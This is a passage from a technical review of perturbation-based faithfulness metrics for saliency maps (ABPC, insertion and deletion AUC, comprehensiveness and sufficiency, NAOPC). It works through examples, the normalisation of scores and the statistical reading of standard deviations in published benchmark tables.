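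Samek and colleagues introduced ABPC in an appendix, where they used it to choose replacement values rather than saliency methods. The gap between the curves is small if a replacement destroys the image at once, because both curves drop sharply, or if it hides nothing, because both stay flat. They compared four replacements on SUN397, using LRP as the saliency method each time. Blurring did not remove information, and the average colour at each location did not lower the score abruptly. Uniform noise, and noise drawn to match the statistics of real images, gave much larger gaps. As they point out, ABPC reflects the quality of the saliency method, the classifier and the replacement all at once. It can therefore be used to compare saliency methods only if the classifier and the replacement stay fixed.

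ABPC is fairer than AOPC in one respect. Removing pixels can lower the model's score regardless of their rank, but this affects both curves, so it largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Effects that depend on the shape of the removed regions do not cancel if the highest-ranked pixels are scattered dots and the lowest-ranked are solid background.

Printed formulas for ABPC also need checking. *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems* (2022) gives ABPC as MoRF minus LeRF but describes larger values as better, although a good map would get a negative value under that formula. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) uses a related measure, symmetric relevance gain, which also combines the two removal orders. Its curves cover 0% to 100% of the image in only ten points, so the weight given to the two endpoints matters much more than it would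 with 100 steps.

### Insertion

For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because a patch restored to a plain canvas has a sharp outline, and the classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region.

On ImageNet with ResNet50, their results were as follows.

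| Method | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 ± 0.0005 | 0.7267 ± 0.0006 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 |

The ± values are standard deviations over three runs of RISE. They measure how much the average changes with the random masks, not the spread across photographs.

The insertion test can be the LeRF test run backwards. In the example, starting from an input of zeros and restoring x₄, x₂, x₁ and x₃ in that order gives scores of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Removing the inputs in LeRF order gives the same five scores in reverse. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, treats the two tests as equivalent.

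Insertion and LeRF removal are equivalent only if both use the same replacement image, which rules out the RISE settings, and if both run to the end, as Gevaert and colleagues note. If both stop at 15%, insertion uses images that contain only the top 15% of the pixels, whereas LeRF removal uses images that lack only the bottom 15%. Gevaert and colleagues therefore class insertion as a test of the high end of the map and LeRF removal as a test of the low end.

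Some papers subtract the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC to get a single score, which *Group-CAM* (2021) calls the over-all score. In *Poly-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) argue for this score on the grounds that a good map should do well on both tests. They used blurred images for both tests and changed 224 pixels at each of 224 steps, enough to cover an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If the blur was the same in both tests, their combined score is the same as ABPC.

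Subtraction nominally gives the two tests equal weight, but the combined score mostly repeats the insertion result. In the RISE results, LIME beats Grad-CAM by 0.0189 on the combined score, and 0.0174 of that comes from insertion. Picard and colleagues found that the insertion result rests largely on out-of-distribution images. *Group-CAM* shows the effect on a ranking, with Group-CAM first on the over-all score even though XRAI had a better deletion AUC.

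Englebert and colleagues also warn that such scores should never replace looking at the maps, which they call the "golden standard". Visual inspection can catch a broken map, but using it to choose between two sensible ones brings back the preference for plausible maps that the removal test was meant to avoid.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung and colleagues start from a rationale, a set of words that supposedly explains the prediction. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

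comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A high comprehensiveness score means that the classifier needed the words in the rationale. A low sufficiency score means that it does almost as well with those words alone, so a more sufficient rationale has a lower sufficiency score.

A saliency method gives every word a value instead of selecting a set, so the experimenter has to decide how many words to take. DeYoung and colleagues first set the number to the average length of the human-marked rationales in each dataset. To avoid relying on one cut-off, they also take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), add up the five drops and divide by six. They call this AOPC. Three of the five cut-offs lie within the top tenth of the ranking, so the result depends heavily on the highest-ranked tokens. The percentages also suit long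 documents better than short ones. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, an input averages 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% are both less than one token.

Edin and colleagues use the same two names for the average over every step. They define sufficiency as the AOPC for removal starting from the bottom of the ranking. For f₁ they report 0.75 and 0.50, which are the table's 0.60 and 0.40 recalculated with a divisor of four. Their values cannot be compared with averages over five cut-offs.

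The two scores can disagree about the same method. The e-SNLI results from DeYoung and colleagues include rankings by attention, the weights that the network itself puts on different words:

| Ranking of the words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Attention does slightly better than random ordering on comprehensiveness, since removing the words it ranks highest lowers the classifier's confidence a little more than removing random words. It does clearly worse on sufficiency, since those words alone support the prediction less well than random words do. A paper that reported only comprehensiveness would have ranked attention above random ordering. Either score can be negative. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, so the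 classifier was on average more confident with only the selected words than with the whole text.

### When the output is not a probability

The formulas work for any number a model produces, but the area has that number's units. Brioso and colleagues, for example, explain a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans. Some of their curves show the overlap between the outline after perturbation and the original one, and others show logits, so an AOPC of 0.4 means something different for each kind of curve.

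Hama and colleagues studied models that predict house prices in Bangalore and the mass of particle pairs at CERN. They replaced one house's features, one at a time, with those of another real house, and the predicted price could end up higher, lower or almost unchanged. A price has no natural equivalent of the point where a classifier no longer detects a dog, and zero rupees is an arbitrary floor for the curve. They therefore measured the area between the curve and a straight line from the first prediction to the last. They call this area ABC. It uses one removal order, whereas ABPC compares two.

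Subtracting the line leaves the ranking of methods unchanged, because every order has the same two endpoints. If the features contribute independently, a random order follows the line on average, so its expected score after the subtraction is zero. For f₁ the line falls from 1 to 0 and has a mean height of 0.50, so a random order has an expected AOPC of 0.50, only 0.10 below the perfect map's 0.60.

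When features interact, the line no longer predicts the random result. If two features have an effect only in combination, the output doesn't change until the second one is replaced, which in a random order happens on average about two-thirds of the way through. Photographs contain many such combinations, so experimenters still have to run random orders to get the reference for an image classifier. Hama and colleagues define insertion as replacing the features expected to raise the output first, and deletion as replacing those expected to lower it first. They prove that the random areas for the two tests cancel on average even when features interact. In one CERN experiment with randomly paired collisions, the two averages were 3.795 and −3.797.

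In the same experiment, a version of SHAP scored 30.4 on insertion and 11.8 on deletion. Hama and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the model's output, which is a mass. A mass cannot be negative, and the model never predicted a negative one, so its predictions had much more room to rise than to fall. The gap between the scores is therefore not evidence that SHAP is better at finding features that raise the prediction than features that lower it.

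They also examined the choice between probabilities and logits for logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier. The order that gives the largest insertion area is the same on both scales, because the probability always rises with the logit. The ranking of two imperfect maps can still change, because changing the scale stretches some parts of the curve and compresses others. The result also does not extend to an image classifier with a thousand classes, where softmax makes each probability depend on every logit.

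Even exact Shapley values do not always produce the best area. Suppose that three features raise the output from 0 by 3, 2 and 1 when changed separately, but that the first two together raise it by only 3.5. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Changing the features in that order gives outputs of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which add up to 11. Changing the third feature before the second gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which add up to 11.5. Hama and colleagues do not regard either measure as wrong. The two can disagree because a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every possible order, while the area depends on a single order.

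## Normalising the area

Whether an AOPC of 0.44 is a good result depends on the length of the run, the starting score, the drop that random removal would have caused, and the largest drop that any removal order could have caused. Each of these has a correction.

### Steps, starting score and random ordering

The AOPC formula already corrects for length by dividing by the number of steps. Without the division, covering the same curve in 100 steps instead of 10 would make the total about ten times as large.

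Averaging gives late steps as much weight as early ones. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) reports AOPC values that rose over the first 10 to 20 perturbations and then dipped. It attributes the dip to the less important pixels, which are removed later and cause small drops that lower the average. If removals accumulate, this can't be the whole reason, because the drop at a late step includes the effect of every earlier removal. The average can then fall only if the score partly recovers as more of the image is removed.

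Dividing by the starting score corrects for the classifier's confidence. A photograph whose "husky" score starts at 0.9 can lose up to 0.9, but one that starts at 0.4 can lose only 0.4. If the mean height of each curve is half its starting score, the AOPCs are 0.45 and 0.20, and dividing by the starting score gives 0.50 for both. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) likewise explain that normalising AOPC, as three of them had done in earlier work, reduces the effect of the original confidence.

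This correction assumes that the score can fall to zero. If the fully replaced image still gets 0.1 for "husky", the first photograph can lose 89% of its starting score and the second only 75%. Dividing by the total drop in score from the intact image to the fully replaced one accounts for this difference, but the result becomes unstable when the classifier gives those two versions nearly the same score.

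Subtracting the AOPC of random ordering removes the average damage that any loss of pixels would do. *Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal* (2026) compares the AOPCs of top-ranked and random evidence for networks that reconstruct cloud-covered images, replacing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the evidence with material from another scene. A random reference can also show that a method does worse than random ordering, which ranking the methods only against each other would not reveal. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP and MAPLE had lower average insertion scores than random ordering.

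Subtracting the same random score from every method's score leaves the gaps between methods unchanged. In the imaginary table of 1,000 photographs, LRP would go from 0.44 to 0.23 and integrated gradients from 0.41 to 0.20, and they would still be 0.03 apart.

### The attainable limits

None of these corrections makes scores from two different classifiers comparable. Edin and colleagues show this by setting the small model f₁ beside a second one:

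f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both scores fall from 1.0 to 0 in four steps, so length, starting score and total drop are the same for both models. With a divisor of four, a perfect map of f₁ has an AOPC of 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the AOPC is 0.90. The two maps are equally faithful, but the second has a higher AOPC because f₂ depends mostly on one input, and removing that input lowers the score by 0.7. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few inputs may be a good property in a model, but they want it measured separately.

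Random ordering removes a quarter of the score per step on average in both models, which gives an AOPC of 0.625. Subtracting it leaves 0.125 for f₁ and 0.275 for f₂, so the gap of 0.15 remains. What differs is the range of possible scores. The worst removal order gives 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂. Normalised AOPC (NAOPC) rescales a score between these limits:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

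Both perfect maps now score 1, and the worst possible maps score 0.

The limits also depend on how inputs work together. Edin and colleagues add two models built from logical operations:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

An "or" term counts if at least one of its inputs is present, and an "and" term only if both are. Removing x₁ from f₃ changes nothing, because x₂ is enough. The best order for f₃ gives drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.60. Removing x₁ from f₄ gives a drop of 0.7, and removing x₃ next brings it to 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.925. Even the worst order for f₄ scores higher than the best order for f₃.

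| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit | Random ordering | Upper limit minus random | Random ordering after NAOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| f₂ | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.183 | 0.33 |
| f₄ | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.092 | 0.67 |

The limits come from Edin and colleagues, and the random scores are averages over all 24 possible orders. The last column shows that the NAOPC of random ordering varies between models. A map with an NAOPC of 0.60 would be well above random for f₃ and below it for f₄, so a paper that reports NAOPC also needs to report the score for random ordering. Replacing the lower limit in the formula with the random score would put random ordering at 0 and a perfect order at 1 for all four models.

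A single map cannot always reach both limits. Under MoRF, the best ranking for f₃ puts x₁ and x₂ first, since the larger term disappears only when both are removed. Under LeRF, the same ranking removes x₃ and x₄ first, which loses the smaller term after two steps and gives an AOPC of 0.40. Reaching the lower limit of 0.325 requires a different ranking, in which one input from each pair is removed first. A map of f₃ can therefore have perfect comprehensiveness or perfect sufficiency, but not both.

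### A misprint in the formula

The equation for NAOPC given here differs from the one in the paper by Edin and colleagues. In both the first version, from August 2024, and the version published at the ACL conference in 2025, the numerator is the AOPC minus the upper limit. For f₁, that formula gives (0.75 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0 for the perfect map and (0.50 − 0.75)/0.25 = −1 for the worst.

The algorithm in the same paper subtracts the lower limit and gives 1 and 0. The paper's positive scores fit the algorithm, so the equation is almost certainly a misprint. The two formulas always differ by exactly 1, so code that uses the printed equation will rank the methods correctly, but its scores will be off by 1.

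### Searching for the limits

Edin and colleagues find exact limits by computing the AOPC for every possible order of removing the words. They do this for texts of up to 12 words, which can be removed in 479,001,600 orders. An exact search can take less computation because different orders pass through the same altered texts, and 12 words allow only 2¹² = 4,096 sets of removed words. Once the model has scored the text with each set removed, a program can work from the smallest sets to the largest, keeping the highest and lowest totals that lead to each set.

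For longer texts they use beam search, which builds orders one word at a time. At each step it extends every order by each of the remaining words, then keeps only the B orders with the highest total drop so far. A second search keeps the B orders with the lowest total drop. Together, the two searches take about BN² runs of the model for N words, compared with N for an ordinary AOPC.

A narrow beam can miss the limit. For f₃ with B = 1, no single removal changes the score, so the search may start with x₃. Removing x₄ then gives the largest drop, and the four drops are 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, which average 0.40 instead of 0.60. With 0.40 as the upper limit, a perfect map would have an NAOPC of 3.67. Beam search can only underestimate the upper limit and overestimate the lower one, so any score outside the range from 0 to 1 means that the beam was too narrow.

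Edin and colleagues choose B by doubling it until the limits stop changing. A beam size of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news texts, needed 1,000. They suspect that the models for AG-News respond only when several words are removed together, as f₃ does, but they have not confirmed this.

With a beam of 5 and a language model of 110 million parameters, the search took about one minute for a 100-token text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The limits depend on the model and the text but not on the saliency method, so the same search can be used for every method in the comparison.

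### Normalising the scores of twelve language models

The first version of the paper covered six models and three collections of reviews. Edin and colleagues posted a revision in May 2025 that covers twelve models, with 66 to 124 million parameters, and adds AG-News and SNLI (a set of sentence pairs). They tested eight saliency methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, integrated gradients and attention.

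On 339 Yelp reviews with a median length of five words, exhaustive search gave an upper limit on AOPC of around 0.3 for one model and around 0.8 for another. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible score for the first model but poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues then ranked the models before and after normalising, and did the same for the saliency methods. They compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

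| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The coefficients run from 0.25 to 1.0 for models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compare AOPC across models, and they suggest that the studies' findings may be misleading. Their own results support this more strongly for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. On the three review datasets (Yelp, SST-2 and IMDB), normalising leaves most comparisons of models by comprehensiveness unchanged but changes many by sufficiency. The lowest coefficient, 0.25, comes from a dataset with only three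 models. Three models form three pairs, so a single swap lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.33.

Large differences between models remained after normalising. With the best saliency method on Yelp, normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for one model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suggest that saliency methods tend to assume words act independently, and that the second model fits this assumption less well. Part of the gap could also come from random ordering, whose score may fall at a different point between the limits in each model, as it does in f₃ and f₄.

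They recommend normalising when comparing AOPCs across models, even models that differ only in their training seed, and when judging how good a single score is. They consider it unnecessary for ranking methods on one model, and they write that it did not alter such rankings. That claim is slightly too strong, since coefficients of 0.81 to 0.99 mean that some pairs of methods changed places.

### How normalising can reverse two methods

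On a single image, normalising cannot change which of two methods scores higher, because both have the same limits. It can change which method has the higher average over several images, because the limits can differ between images. For example, two photographs might both have a lower limit of 0 but have upper limits of 0.3 and 0.8.

| | Upper limit | Method A: AOPC | Method B: AOPC | Method A: NAOPC | Method B: NAOPC |
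|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Mean | | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

B has the higher mean before normalising, but A has the higher mean afterwards, because normalising divides the gap between the methods on each photograph by the distance between that photograph's limits. A's lead on the first photograph grows from 0.10 to 0.33, while B's lead on the second grows only from 0.15 to 0.19.

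Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The raw mean shows which method lowers the score more, counting a drop of 0.1 the same on every photograph. The normalised mean shows which method comes closer to the best possible order, counting each photograph's full range the same. Dividing by the starting score can also reverse the ranking of two methods, because it gives more weight to photographs with a low starting score.

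The extra weight can become extreme. If the limits on a photograph are only 0.02 apart, normalising multiplies every difference there by 50, including differences due to a random fill. If the limits are equal, NAOPC is undefined. An experimenter who only wants to compare models can avoid this by averaging before normalising. In the example, the average upper limit is 0.55, so A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.50. Averaging first keeps the raw ranking of the methods within each model.

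### Removing the same amount of information

A different normalisation is needed when a test removes more of the input for some saliency methods than for others. This happens in "soft" tests for text, which treat the values in a map as probabilities. To measure sufficiency, such a test keeps each word with a probability equal to its value. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes each word with that probability. It then divides the change avoided (for sufficiency) or the change caused (for comprehensiveness) in the model's output by the effect of blanking the whole text. AOPC doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking and removes the same number of places from every map at each step.

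*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this test rewards maps with high values. On IMDB reviews, the map with the lowest values kept 8 words on average, while a map of random values kept 80. The random map had the second-highest sufficiency score of the eight maps, behind Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words.

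Their correction raises every value in a map to a power α, which they choose separately for each method and text so that the average value equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here sᵢ is the value of word i and m is the number of words. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text, and the order of the words does not change. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve. With this correction, the random map came last for sufficiency on IMDB with both language models they tested.

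They still divide by the effect of blanking the whole text, so a comprehensiveness score rises above 1 when removing some of the words has a larger effect than blanking all of them. With one of the two language models, the denominator was too small to keep scores between 0 and 1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and all nine maps, including the random one, scored above 1.5. On the other four datasets, no map scored above 0.82. Grad-ELLM had the highest average with that model over the five datasets, 0.919 against 0.887 for the next method. Without BoolQ it would be fourth, with 0.550 against 0.568 for the leader.

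### Photographs

Edin and colleagues tested only text, and their search requires a lot of computation for images. With a beam of 5, finding the limits for all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph would take about 12.6 billion runs of the classifier. Dividing the photograph into 196 square patches reduces this to about 190,000. At 1,000 runs a second, the search would then take just over three minutes per photograph, or a little more than two days for 1,000 photographs. With 12 large regions, an exact search needs only 4,096 runs, but regions that large hide most of the differences between detailed maps.

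Some saliency methods search for a good removal order, so their results can serve as a partial check on the upper limit. The true limit must be at least as high as the best score any search finds under the same settings. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports that such a search takes thousands of runs of the model, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly.

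The limits also hold for only one replacement value. As Picard and colleagues showed, the best deletion order changes with the replacement, so limits found with black patches do not apply to blurred ones. An experimenter who tests several replacements has to repeat the search for each one.

For one artificial image task, the best possible score is known without any search. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that it counts the white pixels in an image and returns the remainder after division by 30. Only the white pixels matter, and they all matter equally. The researchers removed or restored one pixel at a time, counted the steps at which the output changed, and divided by the number of white pixels. They did this instead of plotting the remainder directly because it returns to zero at every multiple of 30.

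LRP, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP all reached the best possible areas, 0.0246 for deletion and 0.9754 for insertion. Even a perfect order removes the white pixels gradually, so the areas can't reach 0 and 1. The deletion curve falls in a straight line until the white pixels are gone and then stays at zero. If a share p of the pixels is white, the deletion area is p/2, so 0.0246 implies that about 4.9% of the pixels were white. If half of them had been white, a perfect map would have had a deletion area of 0.25.

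Edin and colleagues found that normalising changed the results more on short texts than on long ones, and they give a similar explanation. They suspect that most words in a long text have no effect on the prediction, so both the scores and the limits move towards the ends of the scale. Full runs over single pixels should then need less correction than runs over a few large regions, if the classifier uses only a small part of the photograph.

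In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues built a network that picks the most common of several colours and programmed it to behave erratically when an image contains an unfamiliar colour. They replaced removed pixels with black, which was unfamiliar to the network, although its neutral background was a very dark grey. They then ranked eight saliency methods by the deletion test, by the insertion test, and by how well their maps matched the pixels known to support the answer. The correlation with the ranking by matching pixels was 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion. Without the erratic behaviour, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.42.

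Rescaling between the limits would not fix this, and could make it worse. The search for an upper limit favours the removal orders that lower the score most, even if they do so by producing images the classifier cannot handle. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an optimised removal order can maximise the change in a prediction without reflecting how the model behaves. A low NAOPC for a photograph may therefore mean that the map is poor, or that only a strange sequence of images can reach the upper limit.

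## Reading the standard deviation across images

The number in brackets beside a published mean, normalised or not, is usually a standard deviation. If a₁, …, a_n are the per-image scores of one saliency method and ā is their mean, the standard deviation across images is

s = √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) ].

The standard deviation measures how far the per-image scores typically lie from their mean. Testing more photographs gives a better estimate of this spread but doesn't reduce it, because the photographs still differ from one another.

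### Other numbers that follow a ± sign

Papers print at least three other quantities after the ± sign. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tests saliency maps for networks that find defects on silicon wafers. It reports a mean deletion AUC of 0.432 for the Swin-Tiny network twice, once with ± 0.233 and once with ± 0.017. The 0.233 is the standard deviation across 594 wafer images, and the 0.017 is the standard deviation of the means from three separately trained copies of the network. The methods section describes every ± value as variation between training runs, which is wrong for the main table of faithfulness scores.

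| Quantity | How to compute it | Effect of testing more images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across images | Take the standard deviation of the per-image scores | Settles at a fixed value |
| Standard error of the mean | Divide that standard deviation by √n | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√n |
| Noise from random replacement | Repeat the test on one image with new random fills and take the standard deviation | Stays the same for each image, but averages out of the mean if every image gets its own fill |
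| Variation between training runs | Retrain the network, compute the mean score for each copy and take the standard deviation of the means | Loses only the part that comes from the choice of test images |

The standard error measures how precisely the experiment estimates the mean. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it. In the imaginary test on 1,000 photographs, LRP had an AOPC of 0.44 (0.23), so its standard error is 0.23/√1000 = 0.007 and its interval runs from 0.426 to 0.454. The interval for integrated gradients, at 0.41 (0.22), runs from 0.396 to 0.424. Each standard error is only about a quarter of the 0.03 gap between the methods, so the standard deviations in brackets are not a reason to dismiss LRP's lead. The differences between the methods on individual photographs give a more sensitive test than two separate intervals.

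Random replacement adds noise to each image's score. Suppose LRP's scores would have a standard deviation of 0.224 across images without this noise, and that redrawing the random fill gives a single image's score a standard deviation of 0.05. The variances add, so with one fill per image the standard deviation across images is √(0.224² + 0.05²) = 0.23. Averaging ten fills per image, as Samek and colleagues did, lowers it only to 0.22. Nearly all of the spread in this example comes from differences between images, which averaging more fills can't reduce.

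A saliency method can add randomness of its own, as RISE does with its random masks. The ± 0.0005 that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for RISE's deletion AUC on ImageNet reflects only that randomness. A later benchmark reports a standard deviation of 0.05 for RISE on the same collection, which is a hundred times as large but doesn't conflict with the first figure, because it measures the spread across photographs.

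Variation between training runs matters for claims about a type of network. If each of S copies is tested on its own n images, the variance of the overall mean is roughly

τ²/S + s²/(nS),

where τ is the standard deviation that retraining causes. More images shrink the second term, but only more copies shrink the first. A company that wants to check the maps of one classifier already in use can ignore τ, since it will not be using the other copies.

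### A published table

The later benchmark is by Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods*. They tested nine saliency methods on 100 random images from each of three collections, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and another for CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 for ImageNet. For deletion they painted pixels black. The note under their table confirms that the brackets hold standard deviations over the 100 images. These are five of the nine rows for deletion AUC, where lower is better:

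| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.120 (0.01) | 0.124 (0.07) | 0.044 (0.05) |
| LRP | 0.120 (0.01) | 0.127 (0.11) | 0.014 (0.02) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.128 (0.01) | 0.118 (0.07) | 0.019 (0.04) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.297 (0.20) | 0.153 (0.12) | 0.139 (0.12) |
| LIME | 0.388 (0.21) | 0.221 (0.19) | 0.051 (0.05) |

With 100 images, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation in brackets. On CIFAR-10, RISE's interval runs from 0.110 to 0.138 and LRP's from 0.105 to 0.149, so their means are practically the same. Integrated gradients has the lowest mean of the nine methods, but its interval, 0.104 to 0.132, contains the means of RISE and LRP.

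RISE and LRP differ more in spread than in mean. On CIFAR-10, LRP's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times RISE's, so its scores varied more from image to image. We can't tell from the mean and standard deviation whether LRP did better than RISE on most images and failed badly on a few, or whether its scores were spread evenly above and below its mean.

On ImageNet, the standard deviations for LRP and RISE (0.02 and 0.05) are about as large as the gap between their means (0.030). But the standard errors are 0.002 and 0.005, so the gap is too large to attribute to the choice of 100 photographs.

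### Skewed and bounded scores

If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.127 (0.11) means that about two-thirds of the images lie between 0.017 and 0.237. This assumption fails when the mean score is close to a limit. *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper, gives the same results for the nine methods and adds two versions of SHAP. One of these, DeepSHAP, has a deletion AUC of 0.187 (0.32) on CIFAR-10. One standard deviation below the mean would be −0.133, but the area under a curve of probabilities or accuracies can't be negative.

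If a score can't be negative and its standard deviation is larger than its mean, its distribution must be skewed, with a long tail of high values. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution. If c is the standard deviation divided by the mean, the skewness is at least c − 1/c. For DeepSHAP, c is 1.71, so the skewness is at least 1.1.

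Scores between 0 and 1 with mean ā can have a standard deviation of at most √(ā(1 − ā)), reached only if every image scores exactly 0 or 1. For a mean of 0.187 that maximum is 0.39, not far above DeepSHAP's 0.32, so most of its scores were probably close to 0 or 1. For example, if 84 images score 0.05 and 16 score 0.91, the mean is 0.188 and the standard deviation is 0.32, but no image scores near the mean.

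DeepSHAP is an extreme case, but skew is common in these results. On ImageNet, seven of the nine methods have a deletion standard deviation larger than the mean. Scores near the upper limit can also be skewed. RISE's insertion AUC on MNIST is 0.978 (0.03), and since the mean is only 0.022 below the maximum, the long tail must consist of low scores.

The median and quantiles describe such distributions better. In the example with 84 and 16 images, the median is 0.05, which is the score of a typical image, and the 90th percentile is 0.91, which shows the failures that the median alone would miss. However, the difference between two methods' medians need not equal the median of their differences on each image, whereas the difference between their means always equals the mean difference. A table can therefore keep the mean for comparing methods and add the median, the quartiles and one quantile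 from the bad end of the scale.

Jia and colleagues give an example in which the median helps. Besides deletion, they measured how similar a map stays when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or made noisy, on a scale where 1 means no change in the pattern. For Grad-CAM on a network called DenseNet121, the mean was 0.891 and the standard deviation 0.258, which suggests moderate similarity with a lot of variation. But the median was about 0.99. Most maps hardly changed, while a cluster of images scored near zero, mainly defect-free wafers for which Grad-CAM had produced blank maps. Those blank maps need to be explained, but a reader who saw only the mean and standard deviation would not have known to investigate them.

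### Difficult images and inconsistent methods

A saliency method's scores may have a large standard deviation because the method works well on some images and badly on others, or because the images differ in ways that would affect any method. In some photographs the evidence for the class is in one small object, while in others it is spread across the image. The classifier is also more confident about some images than others.

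Differences in the model's starting confidence can raise the standard deviation of the AOPC. Suppose that two photographs have starting scores of 0.99 and 0.60 and that a method gets a deletion AUC of 0.20 on each. The standard deviation of the deletion AUC is 0. The AOPC is the starting score minus the deletion AUC, so it is 0.79 for one photograph and 0.40 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Both measures are computed from the same maps and curves, and they rank methods alike.

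In general, with f for the starting score,

s²(AOPC) = s²(f) + s²(AUC) − 2 cov(f, AUC).

The covariance term can make the AOPC less variable than the deletion AUC. If the two photographs had deletion AUCs of 0.59 and 0.20, both AOPCs would be 0.40, so the AOPC, rather than the deletion AUC, would have a standard deviation of zero. Two papers can therefore report quite different standard deviations for the same experiment if one uses AOPC and the other uses deletion AUC.

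The high standard deviations that Naretto and colleagues report for deletion and insertion seem to reflect the images and classifiers at least as much as the saliency methods, although they cite them as evidence that all the methods are "very noisy and unstable". LRP's mean deletion AUC is almost the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (0.120 and 0.127), but its standard deviation rises from 0.01 to 0.11. For insertion, the standard deviations lie between 0.02 and 0.04 on MNIST for eight of the nine methods in the 2023 table, and between 0.19 and 0.26 on ImageNet for all nine. For those eight methods, the standard deviation is about five to ten times higher on ImageNet, where the network is also different, than on MNIST. Within either dataset, it differs between the eight methods by a factor of two at most.

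Part of that increase occurs because insertion scores on MNIST are close to the scale's limit of 1 and have little room to vary. But the pattern is hard to explain if the standard deviation is mainly a property of the saliency method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) make the same point in principle, saying that high variance may be acceptable because a test set can contain images of very different difficulty.

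A small standard deviation doesn't show that a method is good either. In the imaginary table, random ordering has the smallest standard deviation, 0.15, and also the worst mean. A method that failed equally on every photograph would have a standard deviation of 0. A mean near the limit of the possible scores also keeps the standard deviation small. LRP's mean on ImageNet was 0.014, so its standard deviation could not have exceeded 0.12, whereas a method with a mean of 0.5 could have had a standard deviation as high as 0.5. Comparing the two standard deviations would therefore partly repeat the comparison of the means.

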